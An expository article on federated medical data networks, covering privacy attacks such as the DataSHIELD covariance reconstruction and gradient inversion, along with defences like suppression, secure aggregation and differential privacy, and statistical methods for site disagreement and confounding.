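In *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023) recovered individual values from a system designed to release only summaries. They attacked DataSHIELD, open-source software that lets an analyst send commands to several sites' servers and get statistics back. They targeted the body mass index (BMI) of 250 people in a synthetic dataset made for training.

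The attack uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The attacker creates 250 columns of random numbers, sends them to the server, and asks for the covariance of each column with the hidden BMI column. Each answer has the form

Cov(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ − n × mean(x) × mean(y)) / (n − 1)

where x is the hidden column, y is a random column and n is 250. The attacker knows every y and can ask for the mean of x, so the only unknowns are the 250 BMI values. With 250 equations, a computer can solve for all of them. The recovered values had a correlation of 1.0 with the true ones, and the largest error was about two trillionths of a BMI unit. Every answer summarised 250 people, so the system's minimum-size checks had no reason to block it. Adding random noise to the answers did not stop the attack either, because the attacker could repeat it and average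 the noise away.

The attacker needs a login. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* reports that no malicious attack of this kind is known, and notes that the servers' logs would identify the user. It also acknowledges that DataSHIELD relies mainly on organisational safeguards and controlled outputs, and has no formal guarantee against the worst case.

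DataSHIELD's developers worked with Huth and colleagues to identify the functions an attacker would use to place known columns on a server. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *DataSHIELD*, describe a default setting that blocks them. For ordinary queries, the software refuses by default to return a table with a cell below three, or to fit a regression with more coefficients than about a third of the number of records. It never returns individual patients' prediction errors. The institution that holds the data sets these limits, and analysts can see them but not change them.

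The default setting still lets analysts select subsets of the data, and they could subtract one subset's results from another's to infer individual records. An institution can block those functions too, but this makes monitoring much harder. If a doctor warned that the dosing system seems to fail in patients on dialysis, for example, an analyst could not examine those patients separately. Sentinel relies instead on its partners' reviewers, who would probably question a program that asked for 250 covariances with random numbers.

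### What model updates reveal

The gradients that sites send for a distributed regression can also reveal records. If a site has only one patient, the intercept's part of the gradient is the error in that patient's prediction, and the part for age is the same error multiplied by the patient's age. Dividing the second by the first gives the age. With a hundred patients, the division gives a combination of their ages, weighted by their prediction errors.

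Neural networks are more exposed because their updates contain many such pairs of numbers. Some neurons respond to only one record in a batch, and for those the division returns the whole record. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) then subtracts each recovered record's contribution from the update, which leaves other neurons with only one unexplained record, so the process can continue. The server followed the rules and merely watched the updates. In a test on a simple two-layer network, with updates from a single training step, it recovered 99.7 per cent of the images in batches of 64, 94.7 per cent in batches of 128 and 17.5 per cent in batches of 256. Unusual images were recovered first, which is worrying for medicine because unusual patients are often the easiest to recognise.

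Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested a different family of attacks on modern image models and judged reconstruction improbable, even from an update based on one image. They assumed a server that follows the rules and has no model of what the images are likely to look like. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, gave the server such a model and let it add components to the network before training. The server then reconstructed images much better, even though the sites shared updates to only a small part of the network.

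Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two care providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The project was not extended after the privacy regulator concluded that the shared model weights might expose patient information. This risk matters less for a network that only monitors a finished model, because it can send counts instead of model updates.

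### Hiding small counts hides rare harms

Under a rule that hides counts from 1 to 10, each of the twelve hospitals has to withhold its count of four harms. The coordinating centre can work out only that the total lies between 12 and 120. It would have received the same twelve blanks if the system had harmed one patient at each hospital instead of four. The hospitals could report running totals, but at four harms a year each, their totals would not exceed 10 until the third year.

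The centre would see all 48 harms with DataSHIELD's default limit of three, but none with a limit of five. Avraam and colleagues say that limits of five or ten are common, but that an institution working on rare diseases may need a limit of one, which hides nothing.

Studies of real patients have the same problem. In *Real-World Antidepressant Prescribing Patterns and Comparative Safety Outcomes of Commonly Prescribed Antidepressants*, a study of Korean hospitals, sites masked counts below five for patient characteristics. The pooled figures count each masked value as four, the highest possible, and are marked as upper bounds. An upper bound can show that a harm is not common, but not that a rare harm has become more frequent. In the Japanese data, suppression affected some measures much more than others, and the researchers treated their BMI analysis as exploratory. Masking removes the most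 information about small hospitals and small groups of patients, so a failure confined to a minority could remain hidden for years.

### Adding the counts without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets the centre learn the sum of the hospitals' counts without learning any one of them. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C each count four harms. A and B agree on 70, A and C on 25, and B and C on 90.

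- A sends 4 + 70 + 25 = 99.
- B sends 4 − 70 + 90 = 24.
- C sends 4 − 25 − 90 = −111.

The three messages add up to 12, the true total, because the secret numbers cancel out. Real systems choose the secret numbers so that each message looks random. With all twelve hospitals, the centre gets a total of 48, which is well above the suppression limit and has no added error.

However, the centre no longer knows where the harms happened. Four at each hospital would suggest a fault in the product, while 48 at one hospital would suggest a local problem, such as a wrongly connected laboratory feed. The centre also cannot spot a hospital that typed 40 instead of 4. Oh and Bui (2026) raise a similar concern in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* about language models that sites adapt to their own data. Averaging can conceal a failure at one site, and the privacy protections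 prevent the server from looking for it.

The centre could ask for a second secure sum, of the squares of the counts, to measure how much the hospitals differ. In this example, this second sum would be 192. Twelve counts that add up to 48 can have squares that add up to 192 only if every count is four, so the centre could work out every hospital's count.

Secure aggregation hides what each hospital sends, but not the combined result. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) makes this distinction for a method that combines immune-cell data, where the released summary might still show whether somebody took part. Comparing results can also reveal a hospital's data. If one hospital drops out and the total falls from 48 to 44, anyone who sees both totals can work out that its count was 4. A network can prevent this by fixing the list of hospitals for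 each query and refusing to run nearly identical queries.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they know. The method adds random noise so that including or removing any one person's record changes the probability of every possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including or removing one patient's record can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely.

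One patient can change a count of harmed patients by at most one. The standard way to protect such a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14.1 at ε = 0.1. If each of the twelve hospitals adds its own noise, the standard deviation of the noise in the total is 14.1 × √12, or about 49.

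| ε | Noise added once to the total | Each hospital adds its own noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.9 |

The figures are standard deviations in the number of harms. For comparison, chance alone would move a yearly total of 48 by about seven.

At ε = 0.1, the total is still usable if noise is added to it only once. A system that harmed nobody would then show 48 or more harms about once in 240 attempts. If every hospital adds its own noise, that would happen about one time in six, and a true total of 48 would come out negative about as often.

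Adding the noise only once requires something that can handle the exact total, such as a coordinating centre that all the hospitals trust or a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides data from the machine's owner. The hospitals could also use secure aggregation and each add a small share of the noise, so that the shares together make up the required amount.

Repeated questions about the same patients require more noise in each answer. Every answer uses up part of a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε. The budget stops an attacker from averaging the noise away, but it restricts honest analysts too. If the network wants to ask ten questions about the 48 cases with a total budget of 0.1, the simplest accounting gives each question 0.01, and the standard deviation of the noise on each answer rises from 14 to 141. Monthly checks would be hard to interpret even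 if noise were added only once, because the twelve hospitals together have only about four harms a month and the noise would have a standard deviation of 14.

When Huth and colleagues tried differential privacy on their example, it defeated the attack but also made ordinary work impossible, because calculating a single covariance used up the whole privacy budget even at the highest noise level they tested. Better methods may interfere less with ordinary work, but according to *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), researchers have so far shown the improvements in controlled settings and not in the largest working systems.

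Noise matters less in larger networks. If 1,200 hospitals had four harms each, noise of 14 added to the total of 4,800 would hardly matter. If every hospital instead adds its own noise, the network needs about 113 hospitals for the total to reach three times the standard deviation of the noise. Differential privacy therefore suits common events and very large networks much better than a rare harm in a dozen hospitals.

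For rare harms, an exact secure sum seems the better first check, followed by an investigation at the hospitals if the total looks high. A network could also let the coordinating centre see exact small counts under contract, and apply suppression or noise only to what it publishes. This would preserve the differences between hospitals that investigators need, but patients' privacy would then depend on the centre's staff and security, which some institutions will not accept.

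## What does it mean when the sites disagree?

A coordinating centre that can see each hospital's results will find differences and have to work out why they arise. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI alert for sepsis. At one, 67 per cent of the patients it flags have sepsis, and at the other only 14 per cent do. The alert could be working equally well in both, even though the second hospital's system seems faulty.

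Say the alert catches 80 per cent of the patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). The first hospital uses it in intensive care, where 20 per cent of patients have sepsis, and the second uses it on general wards, where 2 per cent do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Intensive care | General wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 20 |
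| Of these, flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 800 | 980 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

The last row is the positive predictive value, which depends on how common the illness is as well as on the system. If the centre collects only this percentage, it may blame the software. If it collects the counts in the other rows, it can see that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, and that the percentages differ because the illness is more common among one hospital's patients. The second hospital still has a problem, because six out of seven alarms are false and its doctors may start to ignore them. But it should review where it uses the alert, or the threshold, before looking for a fault in the software.

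### How often identical analyses disagree

Drug researchers have measured how much results vary when only the database changes. *A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies* (Madigan, Stang and colleagues, 2014) reviews the work of the partnership that OHDSI later continued. In one of the partnership's experiments, from 2013, researchers ran identical analyses of 53 pairs of a drug and a possible side effect in ten databases. They did this with both a cohort study, which compares groups of people who took different treatments, and a self-controlled case series, which compares each patient's time on the drug with their time off it.

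With the cohort design, the results for 11 of the 53 pairs (21 per cent) ranged from a statistically significant decrease in risk to a statistically significant increase. With the self-controlled design, this happened for 19 pairs (36 per cent). The databases agreed on both direction and significance for only nine pairs in the cohort analyses and five in the self-controlled ones.

The low agreement is partly an artefact, since a small database can show the same effect as a large one and still miss the cut-off for significance. The reversals are harder to dismiss because there are more of them than chance alone would produce. If a drug had no effect, ten independent databases would give significant results in both directions by chance about 5 per cent of the time, or for two or three of the 53 pairs, rather than the 11 or 19 found. For those pairs, a researcher with access to only one database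 could have published either conclusion in good faith.

Coste, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series for Drug Safety Signal Detection*, studied the same question using four databases from Britain, France and the United States. They applied one protocol, without a common data model, to seven antibiotics and 162 drug-outcome pairs. The results agreed across all four databases for 33.5 per cent of the pairs. Agreement rose to 46 per cent among the 51 pairs with enough cases in every database, so a shortage of cases explains some of the disagreement but not most of it.

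Two American insurance databases agreed on 84.5 per cent of the pairs with enough cases, although the average age was 47 in one and 77 in the other. British general practice records agreed with the French insurance data, and with the larger American database, on only 61.2 per cent. The British records use a different coding system and contain mostly diagnoses made outside hospital. In this study, how each health system records illness seems to have mattered more than a thirty-year gap in age, although doctors in the three countries also prescribe antibiotics differently.

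Sites can disagree even on simple counts. When people fall ill after a vaccination, investigators compare the number of cases with the background rate, meaning how often the illness occurs anyway. *Background incidence rates from electronic healthcare databases for vaccine safety monitoring* (Gandhi-Banga, Serradell and colleagues, 2025) reviews how this worked for COVID-19 vaccines. One European project used a common protocol and data model to measure the rate of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, in eight databases from four countries. The highest rate for 2019 was about six times the lowest.

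A gap that size can determine whether an alarm is raised. Suppose a country gives five million doses and counts cases for 42 days after each. It should expect about 0.8 cases by coincidence at the lowest of the eight rates, and about 5.3 at the highest. Gandhi-Banga and colleagues calculate that it would take four to six reported cases to reach statistical significance with the lower rates, and eight to eleven with the higher ones. Seven cases would therefore raise an alarm or not, depending on which database supplied the background rate.

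### Looking for the cause

Sites can disagree because their patients, practice or recording differ, because of chance, or because the drug or AI system really works better in some places. Aggregate results can help with all of these, but with some more than others.

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. In the earlier example of three hospitals, the sepsis alert caught 80 per cent of cases at hospital A and 25 per cent at hospital C. The standard error of that 55-point gap is about 10 points, so chance is a very poor explanation. With fewer cases, chance alone might produce the same gap.

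The centre can check whether different patients explain a gap by asking every site to break down its results by age, illness or severity. If the hospitals agree within each group and differ only in their totals, the mix of patients is responsible. The centre can then apply each hospital's group-by-group results to one standard mix to compare the hospitals fairly. This only works for characteristics that all the sites record, and it often leaves a lot unexplained. *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest* (2021), an OHDSI study, compared rates of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, among women aged 65 to 74 in 13 databases. The rates ran from 387 to 1,443 per 100,000 person-years. The three highest all came from American insurance data, but another American source was among the eight lowest. The researchers found no consistent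 pattern to explain the high rates.

Differences in practice can look like differences in patients. If one hospital tests everybody with a fever for sepsis and another tests only those who are visibly getting worse, the first will find mild cases that the second never records. An alert that misses mild cases will appear to perform worse at the first hospital. The centre can look for this by asking each hospital how many patients it tested and how soon, if the hospitals kept track.

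Recording is the hardest to judge from a distance. Madigan and colleagues point out that a diagnosis on an insurance claim may be a condition the doctor was trying to rule out, or a code somebody chose because it pays more. A hospital's own records avoid some of these problems but often miss care given elsewhere. A common data model puts these diagnoses in the same column under the same name, but they still mean different things. *Feasibility and utility of applications of the common data model* found differences in coding practice even after six databases were converted to one model.

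Sometimes a site's records cannot be used to answer the question at all. *FedReady* (Xu, Roth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that prepare each site's data for a shared analysis, with public datasets standing in for private sites. The system withheld outcome data for three of ten groups of patients because the local evidence did not support the definition the analysis needed. A less careful conversion would have filled in the outcome column anyway, and the coordinating centre would have received three more normal-looking results.

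Some recording problems show up in the totals. A rate may jump in the month when a hospital changes its coding system, or one site may differ from the others on dozens of unrelated illnesses. But if a site has always mapped a code wrongly and its figures look plausible, the error won't be visible in the totals. Somebody at the site has to read a sample of patients' charts and check how many of the coded cases were real. The site can then return that number as an aggregate result, without sending the charts.

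Analysts' choices can also cause large gaps. Gandhi-Banga and colleagues describe two studies that measured transverse myelitis in similar American claims data from the same company, yet found rates that differed four- to six-fold for people aged 55 to 64. Background rates depend on choices such as when to start counting and how long a patient must have been free of the illness before a case counts as new. Sending one program to every site in a network removes most of this variation, which makes the six-fold gap in the European project more striking.

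To conclude that the effect really differs between sites, the centre has to rule out every other explanation, which it can rarely do completely. The case for a real difference is stronger if analysts predicted the pattern before they saw it, for example that misses would rise only at hospitals with one brand of scanner. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook that explanations devised after the disagreement has appeared can at best suggest hypotheses. Hospitals differ in many ways, including their buildings, catchment areas and laboratories, so analysts can almost always find a difference that seems to explain an odd result.

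### One dissenting database out of six

A study of diabetes drugs shows how far this kind of investigation can get. An earlier team had looked at people with type 2 diabetes and chronic lung disease in one American insurance database. Those who started a GLP-1 drug, a class that includes semaglutide, were admitted to hospital for lung problems about half as often as those who started a DPP-4 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes drug. Conover, Albogami and colleagues (2025), in *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease*, repeated the analysis in the same database and five others. The combined results supported the benefit but suggested it was smaller. One database, IQVIA PharMetrics Plus, showed no effect.

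That database covered only the years after 2015, when doctors were prescribing more dulaglutide, a GLP-1 drug that seemed to have a weaker effect than the older ones. If this is why its result differed, the result was correct, but for a different mixture of drugs under the same name.

The researchers had also split the original database by date. For patients who started treatment before October 2014, the rate of flare-ups on GLP-1 drugs was 0.51 times the rate on the other drugs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.66. For those who started after November 2015, it was 0.95 times (0.79 to 1.15), which is compatible with no effect. So the effect faded within a single database too, and PharMetrics looks odd mainly because it contains only recent years. But the researchers chose those dates because American doctors switched diagnosis coding systems between them. The newer drugs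 and the newer codes arrived at about the same time, so splitting the data by date cannot separate their effects.

The study also shows why a network should compare patients within each site where it can. Among people taking DPP-4 inhibitors, the rate of hospital admission ranged from 12 to 73 per 1,000 person-years across the databases, a six-fold difference. The unadjusted ratio of the rate on GLP-1 drugs to the rate on DPP-4 inhibitors within each database varied much less, from 0.41 to 0.72, excluding one database with too few admissions for an exact figure. If a database misses half of all admissions in both groups, the ratio doesn't change. For the same reason, comparing a hospital's AI system before and after an update is usually safer than comparing that hospital with another one.

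### Putting a number on the disagreement

The inverse-variance average described earlier is a fixed-effect analysis. Its usual confidence interval assumes that the true value is the same at every site and that the results differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis assumes that each site has its own true value, scattered around an average, and estimates both the average and the scatter. Statisticians write the variance of these true values as τ² (tau-squared). Its square root, τ, is their standard deviation, in the same units as the results.

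A common way to estimate it starts with Q, which adds up how far each site's result bᵢ lies from the fixed-effect average b̄, relative to its standard error sᵢ:

Q = Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² / sᵢ²

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ), where wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

If k sites differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1. If Q is lower, analysts set τ² to zero. The random-effects average weights each site by 1/(sᵢ² + τ²) instead of 1/sᵢ².

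For the three hospitals where the alert caught 80, 50 and 25 per cent of cases, Q is 36, when chance alone would give about 2, and τ is 26 percentage points. The fixed-effect average is 67 per cent. The random-effects average is lower, at 53 per cent, because it raises the smallest hospital's weight from 11 to 31 per cent. It does this because, when hospitals really differ, a small one provides almost as much information about the range as a large one.

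The 64 per cent from adding up the counts is still the right figure for the network's patients as a whole. The 53 per cent estimates the rate an average hospital would see. The 67 per cent estimates a common rate, which these hospitals clearly don't share. Cochrane likewise warns that a fixed-effect result may describe an effect that exists in no actual population.

The most widely reported measure of disagreement is I² (I-squared), the percentage of the variation between results that reflects real differences and not chance:

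I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if this is negative

For the three hospitals it is 94 per cent. People often read a high I² as meaning that the sites differ a lot, but it is only a proportion, and it rises as the sites get bigger. Suppose the alert's true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 6 points around an average of 80 per cent:

| Sepsis cases at each hospital | Standard error of each result | τ | Typical I² |
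|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6 points | 6 points | 50% |
| 180 | 3 points | 6 points | 80% |
| 720 | 1.5 points | 6 points | 94% |

The hospitals differ by the same amount in every row, and only the amount of chance changes. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues showed this by simulation in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (2008), starting from 70 real trials of a heart attack treatment. When they made each trial 64 times as precise, I² rose from 19 to 96 per cent, while τ² stayed small and showed no steady trend. A monitoring network with very large sites could therefore report an alarmingly high I² even when the differences between sites are too small to matter to doctors.

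With few sites, I² is also biased. In *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, von Hippel (2015) calculated its average value with seven studies. It averaged 12 per cent when all the variation was chance, and only 52 per cent when 80 per cent of the variation was real. Across six databases, Conover and colleagues found an I² of 47 per cent for flare-ups and zero for hospital admissions, and they suggest the zero may partly reflect how uncertain each estimate was. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the databases agree. I² can still be useful for comparing methods on the same data. For example, *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (2018) found that correcting for each database's known errors raised the share of comparisons with an I² below 25 per cent from 58 to 83 per cent.

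A hospital that is thinking of joining the network, or of buying the alert, wants to know what to expect for itself. The prediction interval gives a range for the true value at a new site:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where M is the random-effects average, SE is its standard error and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of sites (about 2.3 for ten). Take ten hospitals from the middle row of the table. The confidence interval for the average sensitivity is 75 to 85 per cent, but the prediction interval is 66 to 94. With a hundred such hospitals, the confidence interval would shrink to 79 to 81, while the prediction interval would still be 68 to 92. More sites make the average more certain, but they don't make the hospitals more alike.

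A network can also use the same numbers to estimate what share of similar sites would fall below a given threshold, which is a more direct warning. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025) proposes reporting the proportion of comparable studies in which one would expect a relevant benefit or harm. With an average sensitivity of 80 per cent and a τ of 6 percentage points, about one similar hospital in twenty would have a true sensitivity below 70 per cent.

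Prediction intervals need a reasonable number of sites, and Cochrane suggests five or more. For the three hospitals, the formula gives a range from −79 to 184 per cent. Calculating in log-odds keeps the limits between 0 and 100 per cent, but they still run from under 1 per cent to over 99. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) found that with few studies, most 95 per cent prediction intervals contain nearly all the true values, but a minority contain far fewer than 95 per cent. The method can therefore be right on average while a particular interval is badly wrong.

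The new site must also resemble the old ones. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009), which set out the method, limits its use to studies "sufficiently similar" to those already in the analysis. An interval based on ten teaching hospitals is of little use for predicting results at a rural clinic.

### One combined number or separate results

Many analysts combine results without checking whether they should. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model. In 26 of them, the reviewers used a fixed-effect model without justifying it, even though the studies may have differed moderately or greatly. For distributed drug safety networks, *Exploration of Heterogeneity in Distributed Research Network Drug Safety Analyses* (Hansen, Zeng and colleagues, 2014) recommends formally assessing how much the sites differ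 before combining their results, because combining them may be inappropriate when the differences are large.

Rücker and colleagues would judge the disagreement by how much it matters in practice, and would measure it with τ. The network can set a limit on τ before it sees any results. In their example, a reviewer considers odds ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25 too far apart to combine, which corresponds to a τ of 0.22 on the logarithmic scale. For an AI system, a sensible limit would be the difference at which a hospital would change its threshold or stop using the product.

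A single number makes sense when the sites have measured the same thing and their true values differ by less than that limit. It also makes sense when the question is about the whole network, such as how many patients a system has harmed. That total is worth knowing even if the hospitals vary widely, though it should appear beside their separate results.

The network should report the sites separately when their effects point in opposite directions, when they recorded the outcome differently, or when each hospital has its own decision to make. If it knows why the sites differ, it can report results by group, such as one for each brand of scanner. It should not drop a site just because it disagrees. Cochrane calls it generally unwise to exclude studies because of their results, and in a monitoring network the outlier may be the first hospital to see a real failure.

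Waiting for every site to agree would be just as risky. Only 13 per cent of the known side effects that Coste and colleagues looked for produced a signal in all four databases, while 88 per cent did so in at least one. But acting on a signal from any single database risks false alarms, since 59 per cent of the outcomes with no known link to the drug also produced a signal in at least one. Six of those unlinked outcomes produced a signal in all four, so even full agreement doesn't prove that the drug is the cause. The infections that led doctors to prescribe the antibiotics had probably also raised the patients' risk of those outcomes.

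An average can do the most harm when it shows an improvement. Suppose an update raises an alert's sensitivity by ten points at eight hospitals and lowers it by ten points at two others of the same size. The average is a six-point gain, and a network that published only this figure would encourage the two hospitals to keep an update they should reverse.

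## How do networks separate a real effect from confounding?

All the sites in a network can agree on a wrong answer if their doctors choose treatments for the same reasons. Suppose a network wants to know whether celecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, causes bleeding in the stomach or gut. People who take it are older and sicker than people who take no painkiller, so they would probably bleed more at every site even if the drug were harmless. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* explains that larger databases reduce the error due to chance but not the error due to confounding, so confounding is the bigger worry in a very large network.

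### Comparing people who start different drugs

The simplest protection is to compare people who start celecoxib with people who start another painkiller, such as diclofenac, instead of with people who take nothing. Epidemiologists call the other drug an active comparator. Both groups then have enough pain to need a prescription, and both have recently seen a doctor who could record their other illnesses. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* (Rekkas, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2023) uses this design to compare two classes of blood pressure drug, thiazide diuretics and ACE inhibitors, in three American insurance databases. Nearly 1.6 million patients qualified, all with a diagnosis of high blood pressure and at least a year of records before they started the drug.

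Comparing two drugs shows only their relative risk. If celecoxib and diclofenac cause equally many bleeds, the comparison will show no difference even though both are harmful. Doctors may also prefer one drug for certain patients. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2016) report in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* that celecoxib tends to go to frailer patients than diclofenac does.

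Propensity scores can correct for such preferences if the reasons for them are in the records. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient receives one treatment and not the other, given what the site recorded beforehand. Suppose neither painkiller causes bleeding, but frail patients bleed four times as often as others, and doctors give celecoxib to 80 per cent of frail patients and 20 per cent of the rest:

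| | Bleeds on celecoxib | Bleeds on diclofenac | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail patients (score 0.8) | 32 of 800 (4%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 1.0 |
| Other patients (score 0.2) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 1.0 |
| Everybody | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 2.1 |

Celecoxib seems to double the risk of bleeding, but the difference disappears among patients with the same score. Real patients differ in thousands of ways, too many for a table with a row for every combination, but analysts can still group them by score. Within each group, the patients on the two drugs should be alike, on average, in everything the score takes into account. Analysts can instead weight each celecoxib patient by 1/score and each diclofenac patient by 1/(1 − score), which in this example gives a bleeding rate of 2.5 per cent for both drugs.

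Each site can fit its own propensity score, which suits a network because doctors' preferences and the available records differ between sites, and no patient's score has to leave the site. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* demonstrates this in one insurance database, for about 270,000 people who had started taking the antidepressants duloxetine or sertraline. The score used 59,038 recorded characteristics, whereas an earlier team asking a similar question had picked 74 by hand. After the researchers divided the patients into ten groups by score, every characteristic differed between the drugs by less than 0.1 standard deviations, the usual limit.

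Sites can return these checks as aggregate results, and a coordinating centre should look at them before the estimates. In one of the blood pressure databases, the scores of diuretic and ACE inhibitor patients at high risk of a heart attack overlapped so little that Rekkas and colleagues did not present results for them. If doctors nearly always choose the same drug for certain patients, there are few similar patients on the other drug to compare.

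### Comparing patients with themselves

The self-controlled case series, which Coste and colleagues used for antibiotics, includes only people who had the event. Suppose 120 people each fell once during 360 days of records, and each took a sleeping pill on 30 of those days. If the pill had no effect, about 10 of the 120 falls would happen on pill days. If 20 happened on pill days, the rate of falls on those days was (20/30) / (100/330), or 2.2 times the rate on other days.

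When we compare the same person's falls on and off sleeping pills, their sex, genes and lifelong illnesses cannot explain the difference, even if nobody recorded them. This is a big advantage over propensity scores. But anything that changes over time can still mislead. For example, someone who takes sleeping pills during a bad illness may fall because of the illness. The design also fails if the event affects later treatment, such as when doctors stop prescribing the pills after a fall.

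*Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* used this design in three American databases to study whether a class of antibiotics causes bulges or tears in the body's main artery. The researchers ran the same analysis on drugs they believed could not cause such damage. An unbiased method should give these drugs an average ratio of about 1, but the averages were 1.31, 1.21 and 1.18. Because the bias was in the same direction in all three databases, all three could easily have shown a harm that did not exist.

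### Measuring the error that remains

Those harmless drugs served as negative controls, which are comparisons where researchers already believe there is no effect. A control can pair the outcome under study with other drugs, as in the artery study, or pair the drug under study with other outcomes. For example, no antidepressant causes ingrown nails, but doctors might prescribe one antidepressant mainly to elderly people, who get ingrown nails more often. An analysis that adjusts properly for age will find no effect. *Method Validity*, a chapter of OHDSI's handbook, recommends negative controls for detecting confounding, measurement errors and errors in patient selection.

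Rekkas and colleagues used 76 control outcomes to check for remaining confounding. They found no sign of it in two of their databases. In the third, the largest, diuretics often appeared to cause conditions that they do not cause, even after adjustment with propensity scores. The main results alone would not have revealed this.

Empirical calibration uses the errors on the controls to correct the answer to the real question. Analysts take the logarithm of each control's estimated ratio, which should be zero, and fit a normal distribution to the errors, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets out the next step. If a drug has no effect, its estimated log ratio b, with standard error s, should come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² + s². So the test becomes

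calibrated z = (b − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

where z is the distance between the result and what one would expect from a harmless drug, in standard deviations. By convention, a result is significant if z is beyond about 2 in either direction.

Suppose the controls have a mean error of 0.10 and a spread of 0.15, and the drug under study has a ratio of 1.35 with a standard error of 0.10. The logarithm of 1.35 is 0.30.

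| | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0.30 / 0.10 = 3.0 | (0.30 − 0.10) / √(0.15² + 0.10²) = 1.1 |
| p-value | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| Ratio | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.11 to 1.64 | 0.86 to 1.74 |

The finding has gone from strong to weak, and adding more patients would not make it significant. Even with a standard error of zero, z would rise only to 1.3, because the method's errors vary by 0.15 from one question to the next. With these controls, no ratio between about 0.82 and 1.48 could be significant, however many sites joined the network.

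The calibrated ratio and interval in the table also depend on the method making the same errors when a drug has an effect as when it has none. Testing this requires positive controls, which are questions with a known answer other than "no effect". Real ones are scarce, partly because doctors change how they prescribe once a side effect is well known. Researchers therefore make their own by adding simulated cases to a negative control until the true ratio is, say, 1.5, 2 or 4.

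Each site needs its own calibration because the same method can make different errors on different records. In their study of diabetes drugs, Conover and colleagues fitted a separate error distribution for every comparison in every database, using up to 60 controls each time. *Interpreting observational studies* (2014), which introduced this calibration method, estimated that at least 54 per cent of findings with a p-value below 0.05 would not be significant after calibration.

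### Do the controls share the bias of the real question?

Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen argued in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) that routine use of empirical calibration was premature. The method works only if the error on the real question comes from the same distribution as the errors on the controls, and they pointed out that nobody knows how often this fails in practice. For example, a newly approved drug may attract different patients from the older drugs that serve as its controls. In one of their simulations, the controls were badly biased, with an average odds ratio of 3, while the real question was hardly biased. Calibration then corrects for much more bias than is present and can hide a real harm. They also found that it can substantially increase the number of real effects a study misses.

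Schuemie and colleagues replied that no reasonable researcher would keep using a method whose controls averaged 3. They added that the controls need not share the real question's bias, or the causes of that bias, as long as all the biases come from one distribution. To test this, they calibrated each control using the others. About 5 per cent came out significant, as expected, even though the conditions ranged from ingrown nails to obsessive compulsive disorder. But they conceded that they had "no evidence" that this held for questions outside the set of controls, which are the questions a network exists to answer.

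They accepted that calibration misses real effects, and blamed this on weak data and study designs. When they compared celecoxib with diclofenac without any adjustment, the errors on the controls varied so much that no ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could ever have become significant. After they matched patients by propensity score, little bias remained and calibration hardly changed the p-values. This is a good argument for improving the design first and using calibration as a check. If the controls show almost no error, whether they perfectly represent the real question matters less, though they can still miss a bias that affects only that question.

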